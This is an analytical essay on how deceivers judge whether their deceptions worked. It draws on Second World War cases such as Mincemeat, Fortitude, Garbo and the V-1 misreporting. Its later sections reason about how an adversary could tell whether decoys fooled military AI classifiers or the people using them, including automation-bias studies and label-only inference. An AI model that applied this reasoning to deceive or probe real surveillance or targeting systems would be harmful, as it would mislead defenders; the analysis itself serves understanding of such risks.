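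In January 1944, decrypts showed that the Germans trusted Brutus, a Polish officer whom the Abwehr had imprisoned in France and then allowed to "escape" to Britain as its agent. MI5 was sure of him, but it had feared that the Germans expected him to change sides again. If so, they might read his reports in reverse and work out the real landing place from the false one. With that doubt settled, the board above the Twenty Committee approved him for the Normandy deception.

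The British also had to worry about evidence they had not planted. In autumn 1943 they learned of Ostro, a German agent in Lisbon who made up reports from imaginary spies in England. They were afraid that he would guess the right landing place by accident and that Berlin would believe him. A deceiver that sees only the questions sent to its own agents may never find out about such a competitor, and so would not know why its own story had failed.

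### Mincemeat

In spring 1943 the Allies were preparing to invade Sicily. In Operation Mincemeat, the British dressed a corpse as a Royal Marines officer, "Major Martin", and gave it a briefcase of false letters. The most important letter, dated 23 April, was from a senior general in London to General Alexander, a commander in the Mediterranean. The general described a coming landing in Greece and told Alexander he could keep using Sicily as his cover target. If the Germans accepted this, any real preparations against Sicily that they noticed would look like part of a deception.

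A submarine put the body into the sea off Huelva, in southern Spain, on 30 April. Masterman notes that no double agent was directly involved. By his account, Spanish officials took the letters out of their envelopes without breaking the seals and gave photographs to the Germans. German staff officers went through them phrase by phrase and accepted them as genuine, raising the possibility of a plot but not pursuing it. The British learned from decrypts that the letters had been convincing, and an official reported to Churchill, "Mincemeat swallowed rod, line and sinker."

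This was strong feedback because the British knew that the German high command had previously ranked Sicily as the next target, possibly followed by Sardinia and then Crete. Now it sent troops to the exact part of Greece named in the letter and treated Sardinia as at least as likely a target as Sicily. German reinforcements to Sardinia had been falling behind those to Sicily, but from then on they more than kept pace. Sicily's minefields and defences were stronger in the north-west, facing Sardinia, than in the south-east, where the Allies landed in July.

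The Germans might have sent some extra troops to Greece out of a general worry about the Mediterranean, but they would hardly have sent them to the very beaches named in the letter. The deception didn't make them rule out Sicily, which they later thought the Allies would probably attack as well. The British did not learn all of this in time to use it. Masterman credits captured documents for the details of how the letters reached the Germans and how carefully the Germans studied them.

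### Starkey

In Operation Starkey in 1943, the Allies pretended to be about to land near Calais, hoping to provoke an air battle in which German fighters would attack the invasion force and suffer heavy losses. Garbo's network of imaginary sub-agents passed on most of the false story. The planners later abandoned the real part of the operation but continued the preparations as an exercise. On 9 September the ships sailed towards the French coast and turned back, and the German air force did not appear in large numbers.

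The Germans may have failed to notice the preparations, recognised them as an exercise, or believed in the landing and decided to save their fighters until troops were on the beach. Decrypts help less here than they did with Garbo's convoy, because an order to intercept ships has to go out by radio, while a commander who decides to do nothing need not send a message explaining why.

Masterman says that Starkey's objective was an air battle, but he doesn't discuss the result. He is most pleased that the agents kept their reputations, and he judges the deceptions of 1943 broadly successful because they made the Germans anxious about where the next blow would fall. Daniel and colleagues criticised this way of judging success.

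The agents' intact reputations don't show that the Germans believed in Starkey either. The Germans could excuse an agent who predicted an invasion that never came by assuming that he had exaggerated, that the British had changed their plans, or that he had honestly reported dummy landing craft. The British had expected several earlier false threats to Norway to ruin the agents who reported them, but that usually didn't happen.

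### Fortitude

By spring 1944 the Allies could no longer hide that they would land somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. According to Masterman, the deception therefore aimed to convince the Germans that the invasion would come later than the real date, that it would come at the eastern end of that coast, and, after the landing in Normandy, that a heavier attack on the Pas de Calais was still to come.

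The agents contributed to all three mainly by reporting where army units were. Their reports mixed real divisions with invented ones, and fake radio traffic and dummy landing craft supported the same story. German intelligence already greatly overestimated the number of Allied divisions in Britain, partly because some of its analysts had their own reasons for inflating it. A deceiver who intercepts such an estimate and finds an invented division listed under its invented name knows that the name reached the analysts. The deceiver still can't tell whether an agent's report or the fake radio traffic was responsible, and Masterman thinks it pointless to try.

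Shortly after midnight on 9 June, three days after the landing, Garbo's radio sent his most important report, which claimed that Normandy was a diversion and that there were 75 divisions in England. The message took two hours and two minutes to send. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, an article on a history blog, collects historians' views on its length. David Kahn argues that the length impressed the Germans, because a spy who stayed on the air so long was taking an enormous risk. Terry Crowdy and others think it should have made them suspicious, because British direction-finding vans would have caught a real spy. The Germans already trusted Garbo, so they seem to have read the length in his favour.

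HistoryNet reports that the German high command then ordered two armoured divisions towards Calais and recalled the 85th Infantry Division, which was already on its way to Normandy. For two weeks it held back seven divisions that it had been expected to send to the landing area. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Double-Cross*, a short popular handout, reports that 22 divisions were kept around Calais through July and August. The figures of seven and 22 probably differ because the first seems to cover only reinforcements and the second every division in the area.

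The 85th Division is the most informative of these because it had started moving and then turned back, whereas divisions that stayed at Calais might have stayed for many reasons. The order to turn back came after Garbo's message, but the timing alone does not show that the message caused it.

Germany's treatment of Garbo is firmer evidence about his own reputation. On 17 June the Madrid station asked Berlin to award him the Iron Cross, and on 24 June Berlin agreed. On 29 December the station was still pleading for the medal, which had been held up because he was Spanish. By then there was clearly not going to be a second landing at Calais, so his controllers still trusted him after events had contradicted his most important report.

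### How much did the agents matter?

Some historians, including Mary Barbier, doubt that Fortitude made much difference. *British Double Agents and Operation Fortitude* (Maxmin, 2016), an undergraduate thesis that takes the opposite view, summarises her case. The Germans expected the invasion at the Pas de Calais before Fortitude began. Their generals disagreed about where to put defences and reserves, which left Normandy unprepared. Allied aircraft then prevented an effective counter-attack. On this account, the landings would have succeeded without any deception.

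David Kenyon, whom Coldspur quotes, also objects that the Abwehr was inefficient, did little analysis of its own, and passed reports to Berlin partly to show that it was busy. Even if the Abwehr believed an agent, the high command may not have, and the report may not have influenced German policy. Even Roger Hesketh, a main architect of Fortitude, was astonished that Germany's leaders could have been misled on such slender evidence.

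If German generals already expected a landing at Calais, their troops would have been there before 6 June with or without Garbo. This is a serious objection to claims that the deception kept them there before the invasion, but it is weaker for the weeks afterwards. By then the Allies were ashore in Normandy in great strength, and the Germans needed a reason to keep guarding Calais. Their old expectation could have been part of that reason, but it was far more convincing if they believed that dozens of unused divisions were still in England, as the Allies had worked hard to make them believe.

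Kenyon's point applies to much of the evidence from decrypts, because an Abwehr message shows only what the Abwehr thought. It does not apply to Garbo's convoy in 1942, when naval orders followed, or to Mincemeat, which changed the high command's assessments. For Fortitude, it seems very likely that the false army in England helped keep German divisions at Calais, but it is less certain that Garbo's message of 9 June turned any particular division round. Decrypts cannot show whether the invasion would have failed without the deception.

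### What could the British have known without decrypts?

An operation from early 1941, before Knox had solved the Abwehr's Enigma, gives some idea of what the British could tell without those decrypts. They wanted German bombers to attack airfields instead of towns. Under Plan IV, they forged the papers of an air-raid committee to suggest that the airfields were badly defended, and an agent passed them to the Germans through the Spanish embassy. Nobody in London could tell whether this had worked. In 1945 the British captured a German Air Ministry file containing a note dated 20 August 1941, whose writer had accepted the papers as genuine and concluded that the airfields of south-east England were the RAF's "Achilles heel".

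The British therefore had to wait four years to learn that the forgery had been convincing. Enigma decrypts might not have helped, because a note kept in a Berlin office would not have been sent by radio. The note doesn't show that German bombers changed their targets.

Some evidence would have been available without codebreaking. The Germans gave Garbo a cipher that their own stations were using. In 1943 they dropped money and sabotage equipment by parachute for the agents Mutt and Jeff, and dropped more when the pair did not acknowledge the delivery. A service doesn't usually spend money and risk aircraft on agents it knows are working for the enemy. Masterman considers payment a rough but generally reliable measure of trust.

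However, an enemy's continued trust in an agent says little about whether it believed a particular report. The British once ran an agent badly on purpose. They wanted the Germans to notice that he was under British control, form a low opinion of British methods, and so trust their other agents more. The mistakes were "crass and blatant", but the Germans went on believing in him. If a service will trust an agent almost whatever he sends, its continued trust is about equally likely whether it accepted a report or ignored it, so the odds in the formula above hardly change.

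Without decrypts the British would also have known much less about what the Germans were hearing from other sources. For years they assumed that Germany had other spies in Britain who could contradict the double agents. One recruit had instructions to order late breakfasts at the Regent Palace Hotel in London until a German contact approached him, which suggested that Germany had another agent there. According to HistoryNet, the British became confident in July 1942 that no such spies remained, and decrypts were the most convincing reason. Masterman admits that the earlier caution wasted opportunities.

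Without decrypts, the British could probably still have told from questions, payments and meetings that most reports were arriving and which agents the Germans valued. Air reconnaissance would have shown them some of the larger troop movements. But they would have had far more trouble learning whether a headquarters believed a particular story while there was still time to change it, and they might not have dared to use Brutus at all. Few deceivers can expect as much help, and Masterman warned that such a combination of good luck would surely not occur again.

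### If software helps to write the questions

All the evidence so far concerns questions that people wrote. An intelligence service could now have software search its files for gaps and draft a question about each one, for an officer to approve and send to an agent. Any estimate of how much a deceiver could learn from such questions is an inference, and the wartime cases are only a partial guide.

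The assumptions behind a question would probably remain its most useful part. Suppose that a deceiver invents a brigade with a distinctive name, and an agent then receives a question about that brigade's commander. The planted name must have reached the files that the software searched. The software may also have accepted the brigade as real, but it could equally have produced the question because it had marked the brigade as unconfirmed, and the agent does not see the reason for the question.

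Less distinctive details would be riskier to rely on. The chatbot in the case of the Chinese ship described a cargo that wasn't there, without anyone deceiving it. Software that makes such mistakes could produce questions about imaginary weapons more often than the Germans asked about the "crusher" tank. A deceiver who happened to be spreading a similar story might then wrongly think it had succeeded.

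Omissions could become harder to interpret if software writes the questions. In 1941 an officer had to compose each question, so the subjects he chose were evidence of his priorities. Software can write a question about every airfield in a country in a few minutes. If the intelligence service sends them all, a question about one airfield means very little. If it sends only a few, the deceiver needs to know whether an officer or the software chose them.

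With automated analysis, a new report could lead to a new question within the hour, soon enough for the deceiver to connect the two and adjust the next piece of false evidence. But the question would come that quickly because people had been left out of the process, and it might show only that the software had filed the report. A bonus like the £500 for news of Norway would be more useful evidence for the deceiver, provided that an officer still had to approve the money.

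## Was it the machine or the people who were fooled?

In the Second World War, the British rarely needed to know which German had believed a false report, as long as the troops went to the wrong place. A deceiver facing software has more reason to know what was fooled, because a decoy that fooled the classifier will probably work again until the target's engineers change the model, while one that fooled only a tired analyst may fail when somebody else is on duty. But a troop movement, a strike or a question to an agent results from the whole pipeline of software and people, so it seldom reveals which part went wrong.

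Suppose a deceiver plants evidence of an invented brigade in the north, hoping the target will send its armoured reserve there. The model can accept or reject this evidence, and the people can send the reserve or keep it where it is.

| Model | People | What may have happened inside | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Act | The software lists the brigade and the general believes it | The reserve goes north |
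| Accepts | Do not act | The software lists the brigade, but an analyst doubts it or the tanks have no fuel | The reserve stays |
| Rejects | Act | The software marks the brigade as doubtful, but the general already expected an attack in the north | The reserve goes north |
| Rejects | Do not act | The software marks the brigade as doubtful and the staff agree | The reserve stays |

In these four cases, the deceiver can see only whether the reserve goes north or stays. If it goes north, the model may have accepted the brigade as real, or the general may have ignored the model's finding that it was fake. If it stays, the model may have rejected the brigade, or the model may have been fooled and somebody overruled it. The reserve would also stay if the evidence never reached the model.

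Software and people sometimes reach different conclusions. In the case of the Chinese ship, a chatbot misidentified the cargo, but officials cancelled the boarding. The opposite happened in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Nobody was trying to deceive the crew or the software, but an outsider who saw only the missile might easily have concluded that the software had mistaken an airliner for a warplane.

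The formula for weighing the German questions also works here:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that people act if the model accepted ÷ chance that they act if it rejected)

Suppose the deceiver thinks the model is equally likely to have accepted or rejected the brigade, and that the general would send the reserve north 60% of the time after an acceptance and 20% of the time after a rejection. If the reserve moves north, the probability that the model accepted the brigade rises to 75%. If the reserve stays, it falls to 33%. But if the general ignores the software, the reserve is equally likely to move in either case, and the deceiver learns nothing about the model by watching it. The deceiver therefore needs some idea of how closely people follow the software and how often they would do the same thing without it.

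### Von Roenne's missing divisions

At the start of June 1944, the Allies had about 45 divisions in Britain, and a German intelligence report listed 89. A German may have added some of the extra divisions on purpose, but an Allied officer who saw the report would naturally have credited Fortitude, the Allied deception plan.

Colonel Alexis von Roenne ran Fremde Heere West, the German army office that assessed British and American forces. Bowen's review of *Bodyguard of Lies*, Anthony Cave Brown's 1975 book, retells the book's story about him. Early in 1944 von Roenne learned that the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, was halving his estimates before passing them to higher headquarters. His assistant persuaded him to double the figures so that headquarters would receive roughly the right number. The SD then stopped halving them, and the doubled figures reached headquarters. In this version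 von Roenne's motive was bureaucratic, since he wanted to get an honest estimate past a rival office.

Bowen qualifies the story with "if true". He considers Cave Brown's book unreliable on details because it depends heavily on secondary sources and on interviews held long after the war. He also cites the German author Gert Buchheit, who disputed that von Roenne was so important. Von Roenne worked at army headquarters, but the estimates that influenced Germany's leaders came from the high command of the armed forces.

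David Alan Johnson, writing for Warfare History Network, accepts the doubling but gives a different motive. He argues that von Roenne opposed the Nazis and inflated the figures to mislead Hitler. Johnson's best evidence is that von Roenne dismissed reports from Tricycle and other agents as nonsense in October 1943 but was vouching for them by the following spring. That would fit a deliberate lie, but it would also fit an honest change of mind, since the Allies had spent those months supplying him with false reports that agreed with each other.

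According to the history site Back to Normandy, von Roenne was simply fooled. He believed in the threat to Calais and in a fictitious British Fourth Army in Scotland. The site also describes him as a secret opponent of Nazism, and both could be true. The Nazis hanged him in October 1944, after the failed attempt to kill Hitler. This shows that they thought he opposed them, but not whether he had falsified any figures.

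The numbers are also inconclusive. Johnson says von Roenne's office had counted 35 divisions, and doubling that gives 70, not 89. The report also placed most of its divisions in the army group that the Allies had invented for Fortitude, so Allied deception probably supplied many of the false divisions. Whether von Roenne knowingly added others, and why, remains unproven.

An Allied officer would have learned more from any invented names in the report than from the total, because a German could double the total without believing any Allied lie. People who work with software could distort its results in a similar way. If commanders complain that a classifier misses too many tanks, an engineer may lower the score required to report one. The classifier might then report a tank where it rejected the same decoy last month, and the deceiver might wrongly credit the decoy's new paint.

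### Other wrong causes

Sometimes the target would have done what the deceiver wanted anyway. Bowen relays Buchheit's argument that Mincemeat had no significant influence, even though the Germans accepted the forged letters. Buchheit says they had been expecting attacks on Sardinia and Greece for months and had already positioned troops there. This conflicts with Masterman's account, which has more specific evidence of a change after the letters arrived. But someone who saw only that German troops were in Greece could not have ruled out Buchheit's explanation.

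Bowen also notes that senior German commanders easily believed a false overall picture, although many of their intelligence staff doubted parts of it. If software had done those officers' work and flagged the same problems, the deceiver would still have seen the deception succeed and might have wrongly concluded that its forgeries could fool the software.

An article from the NATO Joint Warfare Centre (2025) presents American policy on Syria as a success for Russian deception. After the chemical attack at Ghouta in 2013, Russia worked to confuse the intelligence picture and spread doubt among the Western allies. The United States then backed away from air strikes and accepted a deal brokered by Russia, as Russia wanted. But the British Parliament had also voted against taking part, and President Obama had decided to ask Congress for approval, so the retreat alone can't show how much the Russian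 campaign contributed.

A model can also give the answer the deceiver wants by mistake, without being fooled. A newsletter from NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026) summarises a test of language models on about 1,000 texts each in English, Lithuanian and Russian. The models judged whether each text was positive or negative, and whether it supported or opposed a country or organisation such as Ukraine or NATO. About one in three of the labels for the Russian texts may have been wrong. Suppose a deceiver disguises a hostile Russian text as friendly, and this raises the chance of a wrong label from one in three to two in three. Even if the deceiver could see the label, a wrong one would only double the odds that the disguise had worked.

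### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Experiments give some idea of how closely people follow a machine. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

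The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the others. Whether the advice came from a machine or a person made little difference to them, but they switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

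Training may explain this, but the cadets were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the comparison group, which was barely better than chance. People who can recognise an aircraft on their own need less advice. In addition, the cadets were students taking a survey, not officers with lives at stake.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the comparison group followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. This appears to be a share of all trials examined, including those in which the advice was right. If half of the advice was wrong, the group followed about 18% of the wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a paper on combining human and machine judgements, uses a measure that would suit a deceiver better. It counts only cases in which a person at first disagreed with the AI, and measures how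 often people then adopted the AI's answer, with separate rates for when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

People followed wrong advice more often when a chatbot argued for it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Participants then discussed five questions with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth conversation to test whether this record affected participants' trust.

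When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without those answers, the rates were 38% for the assistant that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong, and Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. In another of their experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

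Intelligence analysts are often like the participants who never learned the answers, since they may wait months to find out whether a brigade was real, and sometimes never do. But the questions were deliberately hard, and people in a preliminary test got only 47% of them right. Analysts usually know their subject better than that. A classifier's label also comes without an argument, and Jones and colleagues found that a bare statement of the answer was much less persuasive than a conversation. The 48% figure is therefore more relevant to an analyst questioning a chatbot than to one checking labels on satellite images.

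When people check a machine's labels, the effort needed to correct them may matter more than argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who were labelling material with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. An analyst who can accept a label with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it will probably accept more wrong labels. An outsider is unlikely to know how much work a correction takes.

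In a NATO planning exercise in late 2025, planners under time pressure ordered an attack because of a fake news video. They seem to have ignored good analysis, but an enemy who had planted the video might well have thought it had fooled NATO's software. Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* gives the account of the company that made the video.

Rauschenbach doesn't say how many planners took part, how many of them made the mistake, or what a group without the video would have done. The company had also given them misleading AI analysis tools, so the video may not have been the only cause. The evidence for the result comes from the company itself, and NATO's published material does not confirm it. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO’s Innovation Continuum 2025 Culminates in SHINE Event* (2025), which covers the last event in the series that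 the company names, describes trials of secure communications, defences against drones, and uncrewed vehicles, but no deepfake test. That omission isn't evidence against the company's story, since the piece covers only one week in Istanbul.

How often people follow a machine's wrong answer depends on whether they can check it, whether they later learn the truth, and how much work it takes to disagree. These experiments therefore don't give a deceiver a single rate to put into the formula.

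### Does automation make a target easier to read?

If software triggered an action whenever it accepted a piece of evidence, and nothing else triggered that action, watching for the action would be much like making a label-only query. Some people expect automation to bring a deceiver's targets closer to this. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, twenty people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. With fewer people involved, it is less likely that someone will change the result, and a faster reaction leaves less time for something else to cause it.

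Speed alone doesn't make a reaction predictable, though. In Kahn and colleagues' account, Maven sends its information to commanders, who make the decision and can still say no. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Applied Cognitive Effects Newsletter* (2026), Chinese analysts believe that NATO is building a closed loop that links perception, decision and execution at machine speed. This is a NATO author's summary of Chinese opinion, not evidence that such a loop exists, and the newsletter warns that the belief could lead to misunderstandings about NATO's intentions. A deceiver who believed in the loop might also mistake a commander's choice for a model's output, and so read far too much into NATO's reactions.

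Even a fully automatic reaction is not quite the same as the classifier's label. The owner may set the threshold for action so low that the system fires at objects its classifier labels harmless, if firing is cheap or ignoring a threat is dangerous.

The opposite view is that modern systems are too complicated for outsiders to interpret. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Advancing Innovation* (2025) describes MAINSAIL, a system for protecting undersea cables and pipelines. It combines sonar, radar, satellite and public data, and raises an alert when, for example, a ship loiters near a cable. If a deceiver plants a false report of such a ship and a patrol boat appears, either the report or a real sonar contact may have caused the alert.

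The same article describes a planning tool that supports both views. Staff used to match requests for information with aircraft, drones and satellites by hand, and the Joint ISR Asset Planner now does this in seconds. A false report could bring a drone overhead sooner, which would make it easier for the deceiver to connect the two. But the tool plans for many sensors together, so the drone may instead have come because a request about somewhere else changed the whole schedule.

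Complicated systems also fail on their own. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study based on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, argues that growing complexity makes it hard for a system's owner to tell foreign interference from an ordinary malfunction. A deceiver would presumably have the same trouble. The study also calls people the most vulnerable element in military AI. If that is right, some deceptions will succeed by misleading a commander directly, and the deceiver will learn nothing about the model from their success.

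Updates make a deceiver's old observations less useful. In the language-model tests that NATO summarised, further training on the specific task improved a model more than better instructions or added examples did. Owners therefore have good reason to keep retraining, and a reaction seen in March may come from a model replaced in April. Units may also react differently from one another. NATO Allied Command Transformation summarises two articles by Taras Kuzio on the Ukrainian army, in which front-line units try out their own methods and pass successful ones to each other without waiting for headquarters. A deceiver who had learned how one such unit reacts would know much less about how another would react.

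| Condition | Easier to read | Harder to read |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | People nearly always approve what the software proposes | People often overrule it or act without it |
| Evidence | One sensor can trigger the action | Many sources feed into the decision |
| Delay | The reaction follows within minutes | Weeks pass and other events intervene |
| Model | The same version stays in use everywhere | Owners retrain it often, or units use different versions |
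| Other causes | The action is rare without a detection | The action often happens anyway |

The two views fit different kinds of decision. Pointing a camera or raising a routine alert can meet most of the conditions in the middle column. A national estimate, or an order to move an armoured reserve, usually meets those in the right column, even if software did much of the analysis. Automation has therefore probably made small, frequent reactions easier for a deceiver to interpret, but a deceiver can still learn little about the software from large decisions.

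Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers who have seen a model be right for months may stop checking it, even if the rules still require a human review. A consistently accurate model would be harder to fool, but the target's behaviour would follow its output more closely, so a deceiver who did fool it would be more likely to notice.

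## Can the target hide or falsify the signals?

A target that knows someone is watching its reactions can hide them or stage false ones. Britain did both in 1944, when Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. The Germans had a problem like a deceiver's, because they could not see where the bombs landed and needed reports from enemy territory to correct their aim.

### The flying bombs

The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft with crude guidance. Burri (2016), in *London under attack*, explains that censors kept the places it hit out of the British press and that German aircraft could not fly over London to look. Germany therefore asked its spies in London where the V-1s were landing, but those spies were working for Britain. Brader (1991), in *Missiles*, an online summary of R. V. Jones's memoir, adds that the Germans did get photographs in mid-1944. But cloud hid part of the city,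 and after three years without pictures they could not tell new damage from old.

The British knew where the bombs were landing. After about ten days the average point of impact was in Dulwich, four miles south-east of Charing Cross, the railway station the British took to be the aiming point. Masterman says most of the bombs fell only two or three miles short of nearby Trafalgar Square. In both accounts the bombs, which came in over Kent and Sussex, were falling short.

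Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the committee that organised home defence, proposed making the Germans think they were firing too far, so that they would shorten the range and miss by more. The agents could do this by reporting real explosions and choosing which ones to mention. Suppose seven bombs fall 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 miles short of the station, and three fall 1, 3 and 5 miles beyond it. On average, the ten are 2 miles short. If the agents report only the three long ones and the one that fell a mile short, every report is true, but the average in the reports is 2 miles too far. With short distances counted as negative, the gunners' correction has this effect:

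new average miss = real average miss − average miss in the reports

The gunners shorten the range by 2 miles, and the next bombs fall 4 miles short on average.

True reports also protected the agents. Masterman notes that if a bomb had hit St Paul's Cathedral, saying that it had hit a cinema in Islington would have been useless, because the truth would soon have reached Germany.

The British could also report where one rocket really landed but give the time that another one did. Suppose the Germans fire one rocket with its range set to 190 miles and another with it set to 196. The first lands six miles short at 14:10, and the second hits central London at 15:00. An agent reports the explosion in central London but says it happened at 14:10. The Germans know when they fired each rocket and can work out when it should have landed, so they credit the hit to the first one and conclude that 190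 miles is the right setting.

According to Brader, the British invented this trick for the V-1. Masterman says the British doubted that the Germans could match a reported time to a particular V-1, and that times mattered for the V-2, the rocket that followed in September. Masterman's account fits the numbers better. In the first 24 hours of heavy attacks, 73 V-1s reached Greater London, according to the official dispatch printed in The Gazette, or about one every 20 minutes. Brader's figures for the V-2 work out to only two or three a day. Perhaps Jones suggested the trick for the V-1 but the British mostly used it later.

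### Evidence the British did not control

The deception would have failed if the Germans had been able to locate the explosions themselves. Masterman says the British could not rule this out, which made them cautious. According to *Doodlebug Summer*, a 2014 post by telescoper on a personal blog, some V-1s carried radio transmitters that showed the Germans where they came down. Jones writes in his memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978), that the radio fixes showed the bombs falling short, but that the Germans trusted their agents more and blamed the radio method. If he is right, the Germans had the evidence they needed to discover the deception but discarded it.

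A captured German map shows that the Germans relied on the agents' reports. In his account of the V-2, Masterman says they used those reports to plot a fortnight's results and placed the average near Charing Cross, where the British wanted them to place it.

The British had less control over Ostro, the German agent in Lisbon who made up his reports. The Germans believed what he told them about the bombs, and his inventions might have pulled their estimate in any direction. The British therefore plotted his false explosions on a map and had their own agents send whatever would bring the combined average back to where the British wanted it. They could do this only because they could see what Ostro was sending. A target that controls some of a deceiver's feedback channels but can't see what the others carry has to guess what correction to make.

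### The dispute in London

Burri cites a government paper of 2 August 1944 that estimated what Findlater Stewart's plan would achieve and compared the plan with two alternatives. The middle figure in the last column below is the difference between two of the paper's estimates.

| What the agents make the Germans believe | Expected German correction | Estimated deaths avoided per month |
|---|---|---|
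| The truth, that the bombs fall short | Lengthen the range | None |
| The bombs are on target | None | 600 |
| The bombs go too far | Shorten the range | 2,200 |

The Chiefs of Staff supported the plan, but the War Cabinet's ministers rejected it. Under the plan, the bombs would have killed fewer people overall but more in parts of south London, and the ministers felt that if this came out "their position would be indefensible". They asked instead for reports that would only confuse the Germans.

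Burri thinks the ministers had a real moral reason for their reluctance, since a government owes all its citizens equal protection. She still concludes they were wrong. Confusing the Germans would also have endangered some people who would otherwise have been safe. It would have made it harder to predict who would suffer without protecting everyone equally, and it would probably have saved fewer lives. *Why moral theorizing needs real cases*, a journal article on the same dispute, describes the expected increase in deaths in south London as comparatively small.

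The Chiefs of Staff tried again and in mid-August got what Masterman calls a grudging directive. It allowed the agents to confirm the German belief that the range did not need lengthening and, "within limits", to strengthen that belief. This permitted the policy in the middle row of the table and part of the policy in the row below.

### How much difference did it make?

The Germans fired their last V-1 from France on 1 September, about two weeks after the directive. The agents had been sending misleading reports before then, but the bombs had been falling short from the start, before any reports could have affected them. So the deception could have worked only by keeping the Germans from correcting this error or by making it worse. Nobody can observe how they would have corrected their aim if the reports had been honest.

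The table's estimates are forecasts, and they look high. Flying bombs killed about 6,200 people in Britain during the whole campaign, so saving 2,200 lives a month would have been a very large reduction.

After the war, a scientific expert calculated how many more people would have died if the average point of impact had been five miles further west. Masterman uses this calculation to claim a share in saving "many thousands of lives". But the expert knew nothing about the agents and assumed that the Germans had miscalculated, so his figure does not show that the agents caused the five-mile miss.

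The evidence is better for the V-2. In the four weeks from 20 January 1945, the real average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week and ended well outside London. The rockets came from the Netherlands, so those landing further east were falling shorter, as the British intended. Successive corrections based on false reports would produce such a steady drift. However, Masterman gives no comparable period without false reports, and a change in the rockets or their launch sites might also have moved the average. The deception probably made the Germans' aim worse, but how much worse is uncertain.

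### False damage and false causes

Bombers usually learn from aerial photographs whether they have hit their target, and people on the ground can change what the photographs show. After the RAF bombed the German rocket centre at Peenemünde in August 1943, the staff made extra craters in the sand, blew up minor buildings, and painted black and white lines to look like charred beams. They wanted the British to think another raid was unnecessary. The next V-2 test launch took place 49 days after the raid.

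In 1944 the Germans made their old V-1 launch sites in France look as if they were under repair, and the Allies went on bombing them. The Germans had already replaced these sites with simpler, better-hidden ones. A photograph of a crater or a repair crew was therefore poor evidence of how well a raid had worked, because both were easy to fake.

A target can also attach a false cause to a real event. Late in the war, the British had too few mines to keep German submarines away from the coast, so a double agent called Tate told the Germans about minefields that did not exist. To make his stories believable, the British let him blame mines for the loss of submarines they had sunk by other means, before the Germans knew how those submarines had been lost. News of prisoners, which came later through the Red Cross, confirmed the losses. Then a German submarine in the same general area reported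 that a mine had damaged it so badly that its crew had to sink it. It gave no exact position, and the Germans assumed that it had hit one of Tate's minefields. They closed 3,600 square miles of sea to their own submarines.

The Germans had correctly learned that the submarines were gone but were wrong about the cause. A deceiver who watches a target's reactions can make the same mistake. If an armoured brigade has to move north for repairs, its commander could time the move to follow the appearance of a decoy there. The deceiver would see a real movement and might well take it as a response to the decoy.

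### The radios in the Netherlands

Britain also received corrupted feedback. Its Special Operations Executive (SOE) supported resistance in occupied Europe. In March 1942 German counter-intelligence arrested Huub Lauwers, an SOE radio operator in the Netherlands, and made him keep transmitting. SOE operators were supposed to include certain deliberate mistakes in their messages to show that they were free. Lauwers left his out as a warning, but SOE's Dutch section kept sending agents.

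The Germans met the agents as they landed and used the agents' radios to report that all was well. They called the operation Englandspiel, the "England game". By the time it ended in spring 1944, they had captured more than 50 agents, most of whom they killed.

SOE judged its Dutch network mainly by the messages the network sent, so the Germans controlled both the network and the evidence of how it was doing. When two prisoners escaped in 1943, the Germans radioed London that the pair were now working for the Gestapo, and the British locked them up when they reached England.

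Leo Marks, who was in charge of SOE's codes, writes in *Between Silk and Cyanide* (1998) that he became suspicious because the agents in the Netherlands made hardly any coding mistakes. Agents elsewhere worked in fear and often in bad light, and they regularly sent messages that London could not decipher. A deceiver could look for a similar lack of mistakes in a target's reactions. Real staffs lose reports and react late, so a target that responds promptly and correctly to every decoy may be faking its reactions.

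The Germans lost little by keeping up the pretence, since each reassuring message brought them more prisoners and supplies. SOE would have had better evidence from something the Germans could not fake for long without harming themselves, such as repeated sabotage of railways they needed.

### The CIA's controlled agents

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 and continued until the FBI arrested him in 1994. He betrayed many of the agency's Soviet sources, and Moscow executed at least nine of them. Moscow also used agents it controlled to send the CIA a mixture of true and misleading information.

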